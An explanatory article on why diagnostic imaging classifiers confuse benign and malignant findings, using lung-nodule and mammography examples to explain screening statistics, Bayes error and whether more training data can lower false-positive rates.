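# Can more training data stop diagnostic imaging AI from confusing harmless and dangerous findings?

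## Why harmless and dangerous findings look alike, and why screening multiplies the false alarms

Diagnostic imaging AI is software that uses a medical scan to estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease. Most of these programs are classifiers, which sort scans into classes such as benign (not cancer) and malignant (cancer). Developers train them on past scans whose outcomes doctors already know. One important use is screening, which means examining people who have no symptoms. Lung screening uses low-dose computed tomography (CT), in which a computer combines X-ray measurements into a three-dimensional picture. Most lung screening programmes invite people with a long history of smoking. Breast screening uses mammography, an X-ray of the compressed breast.

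A classifier can miss a cancer, or it can flag a harmless finding or a healthy person, which is called a false positive. A false positive leads to further scans, sometimes to a biopsy (the removal of tissue for examination under a microscope) and occasionally to surgery. According to the model in *Age-Based Screening for Lung Cancer Surveillance in the US*, lung screening offered by age would produce 3.3 million false positives and 260,000 invasive procedures a year if 14.4% of people took part. Developers usually try to reduce errors with more training data. This works on false positives that arise because the classifier has had too few examples to learn from, but not on those that arise because a harmless and a dangerous finding produce the same picture.

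### From scan to score to flag

A CT scan is a grid of numbers, each measuring how strongly a small block of tissue absorbs X-rays. *DeepLN* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that uses this grid to score lung nodules, which are rounded spots in the lung up to 3 cm across. The program cuts out a block of 20 slices, each 96 by 96 pixels, centred on the nodule. It enlarges the block, rescales the absorption values to run from 0 to 1, and passes them through a neural network, a long chain of adjustable arithmetic steps. The last step converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. During training, the software compares each score with the known diagnosis and adjusts the network to reduce the error. The team had 8,950 nodules from 5,823 patients and used 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing.

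The model flags a finding when its score exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. Suppose two malignant nodules score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.7 raises no false alarms but misses one cancer. A threshold of 0.35 catches both cancers but also flags the benign nodule at 0.6. No threshold gets all five right, because the benign and malignant scores overlap.

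Four measures describe how well a test does:

- Sensitivity is the share of people or findings with the disease that the test flags. A test that flags 18 of 20 cancers has a sensitivity of 90%.
- Specificity is the share without the disease that the test clears. If the same test clears 190 of 200 healthy people, its specificity is 95%, and the other 5% is its false-positive rate.
- AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The five nodules above make six malignant–benign pairs, and the malignant nodule scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The measure does not depend on any one threshold.
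- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the disease. The test with 18 true and 10 false alarms has a value of 18/28, or 64%. With 2,000 healthy people in place of 200 it would raise 100 false alarms, and the value would fall to 15%, though the test itself had not changed.

All four depend on a reference standard, the method that decides what a case really was. In a Canadian collection of 5,997 screening mammograms, described in *Full Field Digital Mammography Dataset from a Population Screening Program* (Kendall, Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues, 2024), a case counted as cancer if a biopsy confirmed it and as normal if no cancer appeared for at least two years. The false positives were women whose mammograms a radiologist had found suspicious but whom further imaging or a biopsy then cleared. Biopsy and follow-up are imperfect, but nobody could count false positives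 without a reference standard.

DeepLN had a sensitivity of 93%, a specificity of 54% and an AUC of 0.85 on its test nodules, so it flagged nearly half of the benign ones. Its positive predictive value was still 86%, because three-quarters of the nodules in the collection were malignant. The benign nodules were also unusually hard to classify, because Wang and colleagues included only nodules from which doctors had taken tissue, and doctors seldom operate on a spot that looks harmless.

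### What an X-ray image records

X-ray absorption depends on a tissue's density and the chemical elements it contains. Lung is mostly air, so almost any solid lump of cells stands out against it. A granuloma (a knot of inflammatory cells, often left by an old infection), a lymph node inside the lung and an early adenocarcinoma (the most common type of lung cancer) all consist largely of watery soft tissue, and each can appear as a dense round spot 8 mm across. *Pulmonary nodules* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds temporary inflammation, hamartomas (benign growths of jumbled normal tissue), precancerous lesions and cancers that have spread from elsewhere to this list. *How AI Can Help in the Diagnostic Dilemma of Pulmonary Nodules* (Fahmy, Kandil and colleagues, 2022) notes that a nodule can also resemble a nearby small blood vessel or collapsed airway.

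On a CT scan with slices 1 mm thick and pixels 0.7 mm wide, an 8 mm nodule fills about 550 blocks. Each block has room for more than 100,000 cells of ordinary size, but the scan records only one average value for all of them. Pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue, diagnose cancer from the form of individual cells and from whether those cells have invaded their surroundings. A CT scan can show these signs only indirectly, where the disease has changed the shape, edge or texture of the whole nodule. A small, early cancer may not have caused such changes yet.

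The breast poses the same problem with less contrast. *Characterization of breast tissues in density and effective atomic number basis* (2023) reports measurements by spectral CT, which estimates density and chemical make-up separately. In one surgically removed breast, normal glandular tissue had a density of 1.18 grams per cubic centimetre and tumour 1.19, with a spread of 0.01 to 0.02 on each figure. Their effective atomic numbers, which summarise chemical make-up, were also close, at 6.88 and 7.04. This shows how little the two tissues can differ physically, although one specimen cannot establish the values for breasts in general. Fat was much easier to distinguish.

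A mammogram also projects the whole thickness of the breast onto a flat picture, so strands of normal tissue that lie well apart can overlap in the image and look like a mass. *Segmentation of Breast Regions in Mammogram Based on Density* (2012) notes that a very bright area can be dense normal tissue or a tumour. Dense tissue also hides cancers. *Comparing a Dedicated Breast Spectral CT Protocol With Standard MonoE40 Reconstruction* cites a mammographic sensitivity of about 88% in mostly fatty breasts and about 62% in extremely dense ones.

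Calcifications, small specks of calcium that appear bright white, occur in harmless breast conditions and around some cancers. Radiologists judge them by shape and arrangement. According to *Breast vibro-acoustography*, round, dot-like specks are mostly benign but become suspicious when they run in a line or fill one segment of the breast, and clusters of varied shapes are common in cancer. Cysts, which are sacs of fluid, and solid growths can both appear round and sharply outlined. In *Assessment of 1183 screen-detected, category 3B, circumscribed masses*, doctors used ultrasound to tell them apart. They left typical benign masses alone and recalled women whose masses were probably benign but not typical. This caution is reasonable because, according to *A Radiomics Nomogram for Distinguishing Benign From Malignant Round-Like Breast Tumors*, mucinous and medullary carcinomas, lymphoma and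 several other malignant tumours can also form round masses, some with clean edges.

### The cues that readers use

Radiologists use imaging cues to separate many benign nodules from malignant ones, and a classifier can learn the same cues. *The role of radiological imaging in differentiating malignant and benign pulmonary nodules* (Deng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each cue occurred in 200 lung nodules with a tissue diagnosis.

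| Feature on CT | 88 malignant nodules | 112 benign nodules |
|---|---|---|
| Mean diameter | 18.8 mm | 12.9 mm |
| Spiculated edge (fine spikes) | 70% | 29% |
| Lobulated edge (rounded bulges) | 67% | 33% |
| Smooth edge | 10% | 56% |
| Calcification | 13% | 44% |
| Cavity inside | 15% | 11% |

Size is the simplest cue for telling harmless nodules from malignant ones. In data from the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), a large American trial, *Solitary pulmonary nodule and the surgeon* puts the chance of cancer at 1.7% for nodules of 7 to 10 mm, 11.9% for 11 to 20 mm and 41.3% for 21 to 30 mm. Size works very well for the smallest nodules. Fahmy and colleagues cite a large study in which people with nodules under 100 cubic millimetres had no more cancer than people with none. Screening is meant to find cancers while they are small, but size works badly at around 8 mm, where there are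 nearly 60 harmless nodules for every malignant one.

Spikes at the edge (spiculation) are a stronger sign of cancer, but infection and scarring can also cause them. *Evaluation of the solitary pulmonary nodule* (Snoeckx, Reyntiens and colleagues, 2017) traces spikes to scarring, thickened partitions in the lung, or lymph channels full of tumour cells. Between 21% and a third of malignant nodules have smooth edges. One patient in the paper, previously treated for lung cancer, had two spiculated nodules in the same lobe. The larger one took up a lot of the radioactive sugar used to find active tumours, but was a tuberculoma, a lump left by tuberculosis. The smaller one took up little and was a carcinoid, a usually slow-growing cancer. Readers also do not always agree on whether spikes are present. The two radiologists in the study by Deng and colleagues scored 0.61 for spiculation, on a scale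 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Density can settle some cases. Fat inside a nodule points strongly to a hamartoma, and calcium in a central, layered or popcorn-like pattern points to a benign cause. But Snoeckx and colleagues report that only half of hamartomas contain much fat, and a cancer can contain calcium because it has grown around an old granuloma. Hazy "ground-glass" areas, through which the lung's vessels remain visible, occur in both early adenocarcinoma and infections, though the infections usually clear by the next scan.

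Growth is therefore a natural further test. For solid nodules, *Incidental pulmonary findings on CT in daily practice* lists a volume doubling time of 20 to 400 days as suspicious; faster growth suggests inflammation and slower growth a benign lesion. Doubling in volume is a small visible change, because an 8 mm nodule grows only to about 10 mm across. Some ground-glass cancers take longer than 400 days to double. Lymph nodes inside the lung can also grow as fast as cancers. Snoeckx and colleagues show a nodule that doubled within a year in a man who had had melanoma; when surgeons removed it, they found a normal lymph node.

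Most lymph nodes of this kind can be identified from the scan alone, without surgery. They are typically flat or triangular and lie against a fissure, one of the folds that divide the lung into lobes. Nodules beside a fissure made up as much as 28% of all nodules in screening studies, and none of those with the typical or near-typical form was malignant.

Cues also work better together. Deng and colleagues combined size, spiculation, lobulation and calcification in one formula and reached an AUC of 0.87, or 0.845 after correcting for fitting and testing it on the same patients. At their chosen threshold, the formula still missed 25 of the 88 cancers and flagged 13 of the 112 benign nodules. These figures probably overstate the overlap among nodules in general, because 1,766 of the 2,078 patients on the hospital's list were left out of the study, having had only follow-up scans. The figures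 also don't show how much more a neural network could extract from the full image than from these four hand-picked features.

### How screening multiplies the false alarms

In a clinic where nearly half of the nodules are malignant, 13 false alarms in 112 may be tolerable. Screening changes the proportions. Take 10,000 people of whom 60 have cancer, a prevalence of 0.6%, and a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The test flags 54 of the 60 cancers. It also flags 5% of the 9,940 people without cancer, which is 497 people. Of the 551 people with a flag, about 10% have cancer. The general formula is:

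positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The number of false alarms depends almost entirely on specificity. If the test found every cancer, its positive predictive value would rise only from 10% to 11%. If specificity rose from 95% to 98% instead, false alarms would drop to 199 and the positive predictive value would reach about 21%. For half of all flags to be right, specificity would have to be about 99.5%. With its original sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%, the same test would have a positive predictive value of 93% among patients like those of Deng and colleagues, 44% of whom had cancer.

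The prevalence in the example is realistic. Kendall and colleagues estimate that radiologists in Canada and the United States find about 2 million of 40 million mammograms a year suspicious, while at most 0.7% of the 40 million can involve a cancer. Even if radiologists flagged every one of those cancers, fewer than one in seven suspicious mammograms would involve cancer. Lung screening selects people at higher risk. *Implementation of the NHS England Lung Cancer Screening Programme over 5 years* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports lung cancer in 1.4% of the 528,686 people who had a first scan. At that prevalence, the example test would have a positive predictive value of about 20%.

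The best-known figure for false alarms comes from the NLST, which enrolled participants between 2002 and 2004 and treated nodules of 4 mm or more as positive. About 24% of its CT screens were positive, and 96.4% of those positives were false. Programmes have since adopted stricter rules, chiefly Lung-RADS, the American College of Radiology's system for grading nodules by size, type and growth. *Transporting Lung Cancer Screening Effects From National Lung Screening Trial* (Su, Henderson and colleagues, 2026) applied the Lung-RADS criteria to the trial's scans. The false-positive rate was 12.9% at the first screen, about half the rate under the trial's own rule, and between 5% and 6% at the two later screens. Around 91% of the positive screens were still false. The false-positive rate is the share of people without cancer who are flagged, while the 91% is the share of flagged people who don't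 have cancer, so the first can fall by half while the second hardly changes.

That 91% comes from applying current rules to old scans. In *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening*, Sakoda and Henderson (2025) find that between 11.4% and 19.6% of lung screens are positive in present-day practice. The chance of cancer also varies greatly among positive screens. In one study the paper cites, 3.9% of people in the lowest positive category had cancer, compared with 76.8% in the highest.

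Low prevalence also makes rare look-alikes matter. Suppose that 2% of people without cancer have a benign finding that looks identical to a malignant one on the image, and that the program must flag such findings to catch the cancers that resemble them. Among 10,000 people, these findings alone would produce 199 false alarms against 54 detected cancers, and more training would not remove them. If the share were 0.2%, there would be only 20 such alarms, and training might reduce nearly all the others. How much training could help therefore depends on the size of that share, which can't be determined from the number of false positives alone.

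When a classifier flags a triangular lymph node beside a fissure, the scan contains the information needed to correct the error, and more examples of such nodes should help. A single scan of a spiculated tuberculoma may not contain enough information to distinguish it from cancer. In that case, the false alarm contributes to the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach from that kind of input. Screening reports count each of these errors as one false positive, so the total doesn't show which false alarms come from too few training cases and which come from the limits of the image.

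## What statistical theory says more data can and cannot do

Statisticians separate these errors by considering how well a classifier could do if its developers had unlimited training cases. That limit depends on the probability of disease given the image. For a nodule, this is the share of malignant nodules among all those that would produce exactly the same picture on a scan. If the probability is 30%, then 30% of those nodules are cancer and the rest are not, but nobody can tell which from the picture.

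### The best possible classifier

Suppose that someone knew this probability for every possible image. To make as few mistakes as possible, they would call a finding malignant whenever the probability exceeded one half, and benign otherwise. Statisticians call this rule the Bayes classifier, and its error rate is the Bayes error. The rule still makes mistakes. Among nodules with a 30% probability of cancer, it is wrong about 30 in every 100, and the opposite answer would be wrong about 70. The unavoidable error for each image is therefore the smaller of the two class probabilities. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, write the Bayes error as an average of these:

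Bayes error = average, over all images, of the smaller of P(malignant | image) and P(benign | image)

P(malignant | image) is the probability that the finding is malignant, given the image. For example, suppose that we scan 1,000 nodules with a scanner that can produce only three different pictures.

| Picture | Nodules | Malignant | Best answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, beside a fissure | 500 | 0 | Benign | 0 |
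| Round, smooth edge | 300 | 30 | Benign | 30 missed cancers |
| Round, spiculated edge | 200 | 120 | Malignant | 80 false alarms |

The Bayes error is 110 in 1,000, or 11%. A program trained on a million spiculated nodules would estimate very precisely that 60% of them are malignant, but it would still have to give the same answer for all of them because they look the same.

Physicists who design scanners call the best possible classifier the ideal observer. *Approximating the Ideal Observer and Hotelling Observer for binary signal detection tasks* (2019) describes it as the upper limit on performance in detecting a signal such as a tumour, and as a guide for improving the equipment. It can serve as a guide because the limit depends on the patients and on what the scanner records, not on any particular program. Researchers often know the ideal observer only approximately, as Gifford (2026)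 notes in *Likelihood ratio for a binary Bayesian classifier under a noise-exclusion model*.

### Two overlapping curves

A continuous example is more useful, because real images don't come in three varieties. Suppose each nodule gets a score, and that score is the only thing anyone knows about the nodule. The scores of benign nodules follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on 0, and those of malignant nodules follow one centred on 2. Both curves have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, so their centres are two standard deviations apart.

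With equal numbers of benign and malignant nodules, the curves cross at a score of 1. A nodule that scores 0 has a 12% probability of cancer, one that scores 1 has a 50% probability, and one that scores 2 has an 88% probability. The Bayes classifier flags every nodule that scores above 1. It wrongly flags 15.9% of benign nodules and misses 15.9% of malignant ones, so the Bayes error is 15.9%. The AUC is 0.92.

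A screening programme would not accept missing one cancer in six. To catch 95% of the cancers, it would have to lower the threshold to about 0.36, which would also flag 36% of the benign nodules. To catch 99%, it would have to flag 63% of the benign nodules.

No other way of using the score can improve on these figures. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, proves. The likelihood ratio of a score is how common that score is among malignant nodules divided by how common it is among benign ones. It measures how many cancers a programme catches for each false alarm it accepts. The best policy is to flag the scores with the highest ratios first and stop when the permitted number of false alarms is reached. In the two-curve example, the ratio rises steadily with the score, so a single threshold already follows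 this policy. At 95% sensitivity, the lowest false-positive rate that any program could reach from this score is therefore 36%.

### Why the error rate misleads in screening

The Bayes error gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight, and it changes with prevalence, which makes it almost useless in screening. The formula in Noshad, Xu and Hero (2019), *Learning to Benchmark*, implies that the Bayes error cannot exceed the share of the rarer class, because a programme that flags nobody is wrong only about the people who have cancer. At a prevalence of 0.6%, the Bayes error is at most 0.6%, however badly the images separate the two groups.

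Suppthe 10,000 people in the earlier screening example, 60 of whom have cancer, have scores that follow the two curves. Before anyone looks at a scan, the odds against cancer are about 166 to 1. A person who scores 2, the centre of the malignant curve, has only a 4% probability of cancer. The probability passes one half only at a score of about 3.56, so the error-minimising rule puts its threshold there. The rule flags about four of the 60 people with cancer and two of the 9,940 without. It misses 94% of the cancers, and its error rate of 0.58% is hardly better than the 0.60% from flagging nobody.

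A threshold that catches 95% of the cancers (57) also raises about 3,590 false alarms. Its error rate is about 36%, roughly 60 times that of the rule that misses nearly every cancer. Programmes can still reasonably prefer it, because missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm. The lower threshold flags people whose probability of cancer is as small as one in 600, which makes sense if missing a cancer is about 600 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thinks it is only 100 times as bad would choose a higher threshold, but from the same set of trade-offs.

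That set of trade-offs is the real limit. Plotting the best achievable sensitivity against each false-positive rate gives an ROC curve, which is the same at every prevalence for a given kind of image. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, summarise this curve in two ways: by the highest achievable AUC, and by the lowest achievable average of the false-positive rate and the share of cancers missed. In the two-curve example these are 0.92 and 15.9%, whether cancer is common or rare.

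Even the AUC can omit what matters to a screening programme. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* shows two ROC curves with equal areas, but at a false-positive rate of 10%, one reaches a sensitivity of 80% and the other only 50%. For screening, it is clearer to fix the sensitivity and find the lowest false-positive rate that achieves it.

### Where a trained program's errors come from

Developers never know the true probabilities. They have a finite number of cases and a program that can express only certain rules. von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, divide the resulting error accordingly:

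error of the trained program = Bayes error + error from a limited model + error from limited data

The error from a limited model, or approximation error, is the difference in error rate between the Bayes classifier and the best rule the program could express. The error from limited data, or estimation error, is the difference between that best rule and the one the program learned from its training cases. If a program misclassifies 24% of cases in the two-curve task, 15.9 points are Bayes error, and perhaps another 2.1 come from the limited model and 6 from limited data.

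For example, a solid nodule is suspicious if its doubling time is between 20 and 400 days. A program that can set only one cut-off on doubling time cannot represent this range, so it would do badly even if a million cases let it find the best position for that cut-off. A program with two cut-offs can represent the range, but after 30 cases it might set them at 60 and 250 days. More cases would move them closer to the best positions. Even with the best cut-offs, the program would misclassify the benign nodules that double in 200 days and the cancers that double in 500. These errors are part of the Bayes error for doubling time alone.

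More training data helps most with rare findings. If one in 1,000 nodules is of a particular harmless type, a training set of 1,000 nodules contains one example on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. A set of 100,000 contains about 100, and a program trained on that many can learn to tell them from cancer, provided that they look different.

A larger model can express more rules, which reduces the error that comes from the model's limits, but with the same number of cases it may choose a worse rule. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe this as a trade-off between the two errors, which explains why developers usually enlarge models and training sets together. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a version for language models in which the avoidable error depends on whichever is scarcer, model size or data. Enlarging one far beyond the other gains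 almost nothing, and enlarging both does not reduce the irreducible error. *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that training a neural network may also fail to converge on the best rule, and more cases may not fix that.

With a suitable method, both avoidable errors can vanish as training data grows. The k-nearest-neighbour method compares a new case with the k most similar training cases and takes a majority vote. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe a 1977 theorem by Stone, which shows that the method's error approaches the Bayes error for any population of cases, as long as k grows with the number of training cases but more slowly. If k stays at 1, the error can stay above the Bayes error. In their example, every case has a 90% chance of belonging to one class, so the Bayes error is 10%, but a program that copies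 the label of the single nearest case is wrong 18% of the time, however many training cases it has.

The theory also doesn't guarantee that error will fall quickly as data is added. According to *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), for every learning method there is some population of cases on which its error approaches the Bayes error, the lowest error any method could achieve, arbitrarily slowly. Theory can therefore establish that this minimum exists, but not how many scans a developer would need to get near it.

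### A learning curve with a floor

A learning curve plots performance against the number of training cases. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) describes three stages. With very few cases, the program does little better than guessing. With more cases, its error falls steadily, and finally it levels off at a floor. The paper reports this last stage only in toy problems, not yet in any real application.

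For the two-curve example, a simple invented formula gives the false-positive rate at 95% sensitivity after training on n cases:

false-positive rate = 36% + 632% / √n

The 36% is the floor. The rest is excess that more cases can remove, and it falls with the square root of their number.

| Training cases | False-positive rate | Excess above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56% | 20 points |
| 10,000 | 42% | 6 points |
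| 100,000 | 38% | 2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 0.6 points |

The first tenfold increase adds 9,000 cases and removes 14 points. The second adds 90,000 cases and removes four points, a smaller gain than a team that had seen only the first two rows might reasonably expect. The last adds 900,000 cases and removes little more than one point. Halving the excess at any stage takes four times as many cases.

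Real curves can be steeper or flatter than this. A square root corresponds to an exponent of 0.5, and *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) cites fitted values of 0.3 and 0.7 for error rates. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) derives a curve from first principles for a simple classifier that estimates the centre of each class from training cases. If each case has 2,000 noisy measurements, the classes are two standard deviations apart in total, and the class sizes are equal, the formula gives an error of about 24.0% after 1,000 training cases per class, 17.0% after 10,000 and 16.0% after 100,000. The error above the floor shrinks faster than in the invented curve, but the floor is again 15.9%.

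### More cases or more information

Now suppose doctors take a second measurement of each nodule, such as its growth since an earlier scan. The benign and malignant curves for this measurement lie 1.5 standard deviations apart, so it is a weaker test than the original score. Suppose also that the two measurements are independent within each group, meaning that among benign nodules, and likewise among malignant ones, a high value on one doesn't make a high value on the other any more likely.

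Under these conditions the squares of the separations add, so the combined separation is √(2² + 1.5²), or 2.5 standard deviations. To achieve this, the program must weight each measurement in proportion to its separation. A nodule that scored 1 on the first measurement had an even chance of being malignant. If its second measurement is at the centre of the benign curve, the probability drops to about 25%.

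| Sensitivity | Lowest false-positive rate, first measurement only | Lowest false-positive rate, both measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24% | 11% |
| 95% | 36% | 20% |
| 99% | 63% | 43% |

At 95% sensitivity, the second measurement lowers the floor from 36% to about 20%. Among the 10,000 people in the screening example, unavoidable false alarms fall from about 3,590 to 1,950. Another million cases with only the first measurement could not lower the floor. The program needs some cases with both measurements to learn how to combine them, but the floor falls because of the added information, not the number of cases.

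The gain depends heavily on how independent the two measurements are. If their correlation within each class were 0.5, the floor would fall only to about 33%. At 0.75, the second measurement would add nothing, because the first would already contain all its useful information.

Adding a second measurement may not help, but it can never raise the lowest achievable error rate. Anyone with both measurements can ignore the second and apply the best rule for the first alone. The best rule for both must therefore be at least as good.

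Discarding or processing input cannot lower the error floor. Suppose a program sharpens a scan and then classifies the result. Together, those steps are one way of classifying the original scan, so they cannot beat the best way of classifying it. Turgeman and Tirer prove this formally for two classes, including when the processing has a random element. The argument also holds at each fixed sensitivity, so it applies to the whole trade-off between sensitivity and specificity as well as to the error rate.

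The three-picture example shows how discarding information can raise the Bayes error. If a blurred scanner could not show spikes, the 300 smooth and 200 spiculated nodules would produce the same picture. Of those 500 nodules, 150 are malignant, so the best answer would be "benign", which would be wrong 150 times. The Bayes error would rise from 11% to 15%. If the blur instead merged the flat nodules with the smooth ones, the best answer for both would still be "benign", and the Bayes error would stay at 11%.

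Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, tested this distinction on standard collections of photographs. Reversible changes to the pixels, which scramble an image without losing anything, left the learning curves almost unchanged. Compression that threw information away raised the level at which the curves flattened. They measured prediction loss (a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) and not false positives, but the pattern is what the theory predicts. In their formula, lost information does harm twice. A program needs more cases to reach the same precision, and it also ends up at a higher floor:

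floor = E + κ(1 − ρ)^μ

E is the floor with the original input, and ρ is the share of the input's information about the correct answer that survives. The positive constants κ and μ describe how much the lost information matters. When all of that information survives, ρ is 1 and the floor stays at E. Earlier formulas treated degraded data as a smaller quantity of good data, so they predicted that enough of it would make up for the damage.

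Processing the input still often helps in practice, because real training sets are finite. Turgeman and Tirer prove that, for their classifier with equal class sizes, a well-chosen reduction of the input lowers the error at any finite number of training cases. Halving the 2,000 measurements, without losing any of the difference between the classes, would cut the error from 24.0% to 20.7% at 1,000 cases per class. At 100,000 per class, the gain would be less than a tenth of a percentage point. Cropping a scan to a small block around the nodule, as Wang and colleagues did for DeepLN, may discard useful signs elsewhere in the lung, but it also leaves the program far less irrelevant variation to learn to ignore.

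### Overlap in a few features is not overlap in the image

The 36% floor in the two-curve example applies only to the score, and the floor for the full scan may be much lower. This is the main objection to pessimism about more data. Size, shape and density summarize an image, and a summary can only lose information. When benign and malignant nodules overlap on these features, the overlap limits how well a program can do with those features alone. The AUC of about 0.85 that Deng and colleagues obtained from four features is therefore not a ceiling for a neural network that receives the whole scan.

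Many weak signs can add up to a strong one. Suppose a scan contains 100 independent features, and the classes differ by 0.3 standard deviations on each. Each feature alone gives an AUC of 0.58, little better than guessing, so a radiologist who inspected them one at a time would probably dismiss them all. Together they separate the classes by three standard deviations, which gives an AUC of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of about 9% at 95% sensitivity.

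Features that each overlap completely between two classes can still separate them perfectly when combined. For example, a nodule's rim density and core density might each cover the same range in both classes, but match in every benign nodule and differ in every malignant one. A program that compared the two densities would make no errors, although neither would be useful alone. Finding such combinations may take many cases, so more training data could remove some false alarms that looked irreducible.

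The objection shows only that the floor could be lower. Features of the same nodule often share a cause, and even slight correlation between them removes most of the gain from combining them. If every pair of the 100 weak features had a correlation of 0.1 within each class, their combined separation would be 0.9 standard deviations instead of three. Combining features also cannot recover a difference between cells that the scanner averaged away.

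Some researchers infer a high error floor from the kinds of errors that remain. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) found that a well-trained model's remaining mistakes on microscope images clustered among cell types that look alike or stain weakly. The paper suggests that the cause is the data, not the size of the model. That is plausible, but having too few cases would produce much the same pattern, since similar classes need the most examples to tell apart. Ishida and colleagues expect medical images to have a higher Bayes error than ordinary photographs because even trained staff disagree about the correct label. This disagreement is also weak evidence, because an image may contain a difference that people have not learned to use. Bayes error is also hard to measure directly. In *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*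 (2025), Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi needed 2,500 simulated cases per class for a usefully precise estimate with only four features, whereas DeepLN's block contains 184,320 values.

### What the theory assumes

The standard theory assumes that the training cases are independent draws from the population in which the program will be used. Medical collections often break this assumption. DeepLN's hospital collection, for example, was three-quarters malignant. On the two curves, the threshold that minimises errors for such a hospital is 0.45, which would flag 33% of healthy people in a screening programme. If the proportion of cancers is the only difference between the hospital and screening, the screening programme can keep the score and choose its own threshold.

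The problem is harder if benign nodules look different in screening patients than in hospital patients. More hospital cases would then bring the program closer to the best rule for hospital patients, which may be a poor rule for screening. Cases from the screening population could help a great deal, but adding them would change the kind of data as well as the amount.

The three-part split also assumes that the labels are right. Wrong labels and overlapping images have the same effect on the class probabilities a program learns, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out, so they can't be distinguished using a learning curve. Suppose that 5% of the labels in the two-curve example are wrong at random, equally often in each class. Measured against those labels, the best possible rule would appear to have an error rate of 19.3%, although its true error rate is still 15.9%. With enough cases, a program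 would still find the correct threshold of 1, because these random mistakes don't move the point where the two classes are equally likely. Consistent mistakes do more damage. If doctors regularly label one type of harmless nodule as cancer, more cases labelled the same way will train the program to repeat the mistake more reliably.

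## Attempts to measure how much overlap is irreducible

For a real task, such as telling benign from malignant nodules on CT, the error rate of the best existing program is only an upper limit on the floor, the lowest error rate any program could achieve. If that program misclassifies 24% of nodules, the floor could be anywhere from 0 to 24%. A flat learning curve doesn't show that the program has reached the floor, because a limited model or a badly chosen crop of the scan would also flatten the curve.

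Chance also makes it harder to compare a program's error rate with the floor. Wheat and colleagues knew the best possible rule for their data because they had simulated it, and they applied that rule to test sets of 1,000 cases per class. In 95% of the sets, its error rate fell between 1.9 percentage points below the true floor and 1.7 points above it. A program can therefore appear to beat the floor by chance on a test set of this size.

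### Bounds from the nearest neighbour

The oldest practical approach uses a program that copies the label of the most similar training case. Suppose that 30% of the nodules that look a certain way are malignant. With unlimited training cases, a new nodule of this kind has a nearly identical match, which also has a 30% chance of being malignant. The program errs whenever the two diagnoses differ, which happens 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. The best possible rule would call all these nodules benign and err 30% of the time.

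In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved what this implies for a whole population of cases:

floor ≤ nearest-neighbour error ≤ 2 × floor × (1 − floor)

Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, use the inequality in reverse, to get a lower limit on the floor from an error rate that anyone can measure. For two classes it becomes:

floor ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2 × nearest-neighbour error)) / 2

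In the two-curve example, the nearest-neighbour program would be wrong about 22.5% of the time, however many training cases it had. The formula gives (1 − √0.55) / 2, or 12.9%. From these figures alone, a developer would conclude that the floor lies between 12.9% and 22.5%. The true value, 15.9%, is within that range, but the range is nearly ten points wide and more data would not narrow it.

With a finite number of cases even these limits can fail, because the nearest neighbour of a complicated image may not be very near. Renggli and colleagues try to address this with Snoopy, a program that estimates whether a target accuracy is realistic before developers pay for training. It passes each case through several neural networks that other people have already trained, each of which reduces the case to a shorter list of features. Snoopy then calculates the lower limit from each list and keeps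 the smallest, because a network can discard information but can't add any. Most of the lists will therefore make the task look harder than it is.

Snoopy did well on six collections of photographs and text whose main flaw was wrong labels. Medical scans would be a harder test. If all the available networks had learned from everyday photographs, they might all discard the faint textures that separate two kinds of nodule, and even the smallest estimate would then be too high.

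Noshad and colleagues estimate the lowest achievable error rate itself instead of a range. Their method draws a small ball around each case, counts the benign and malignant cases inside it, and uses the ratio to estimate the likelihood ratio at that point. The guarantee for the simple version weakens quickly as features are added. With four features and the smoothest curves the theorem allows, halving the bound on its squared error takes about six times as many cases. With 100 features, it takes about 10¹⁵ times as many. A refined version avoids this penalty, but only if the curves have at least as many derivatives as there are features, which nobody can check for a CT scan.

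Wheat and colleagues tested such estimators on four kinds of awkward simulated data: two simple clusters, several interleaved clusters from each class, three clusters in a row with a sphere of the other class around the middle one, and concentric spheres. They calculated each true floor from about a million simulated cases, then ran the estimators at least 2,500 times per set-up. An estimator passed if 95% of its errors fell within a range of five percentage points.

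Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate overall, but they often failed this test. On the interleaved clusters, with 20 features and 1,000 cases per class, one version's estimates ranged from 10.4 points too high to 0.3 points too low, and another's from 5.0 points too high to 9.6 points too low. Errors that large make the estimate useless to a developer who wants to know whether a 20% error rate can still be reduced.

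### Averaging the smaller probability

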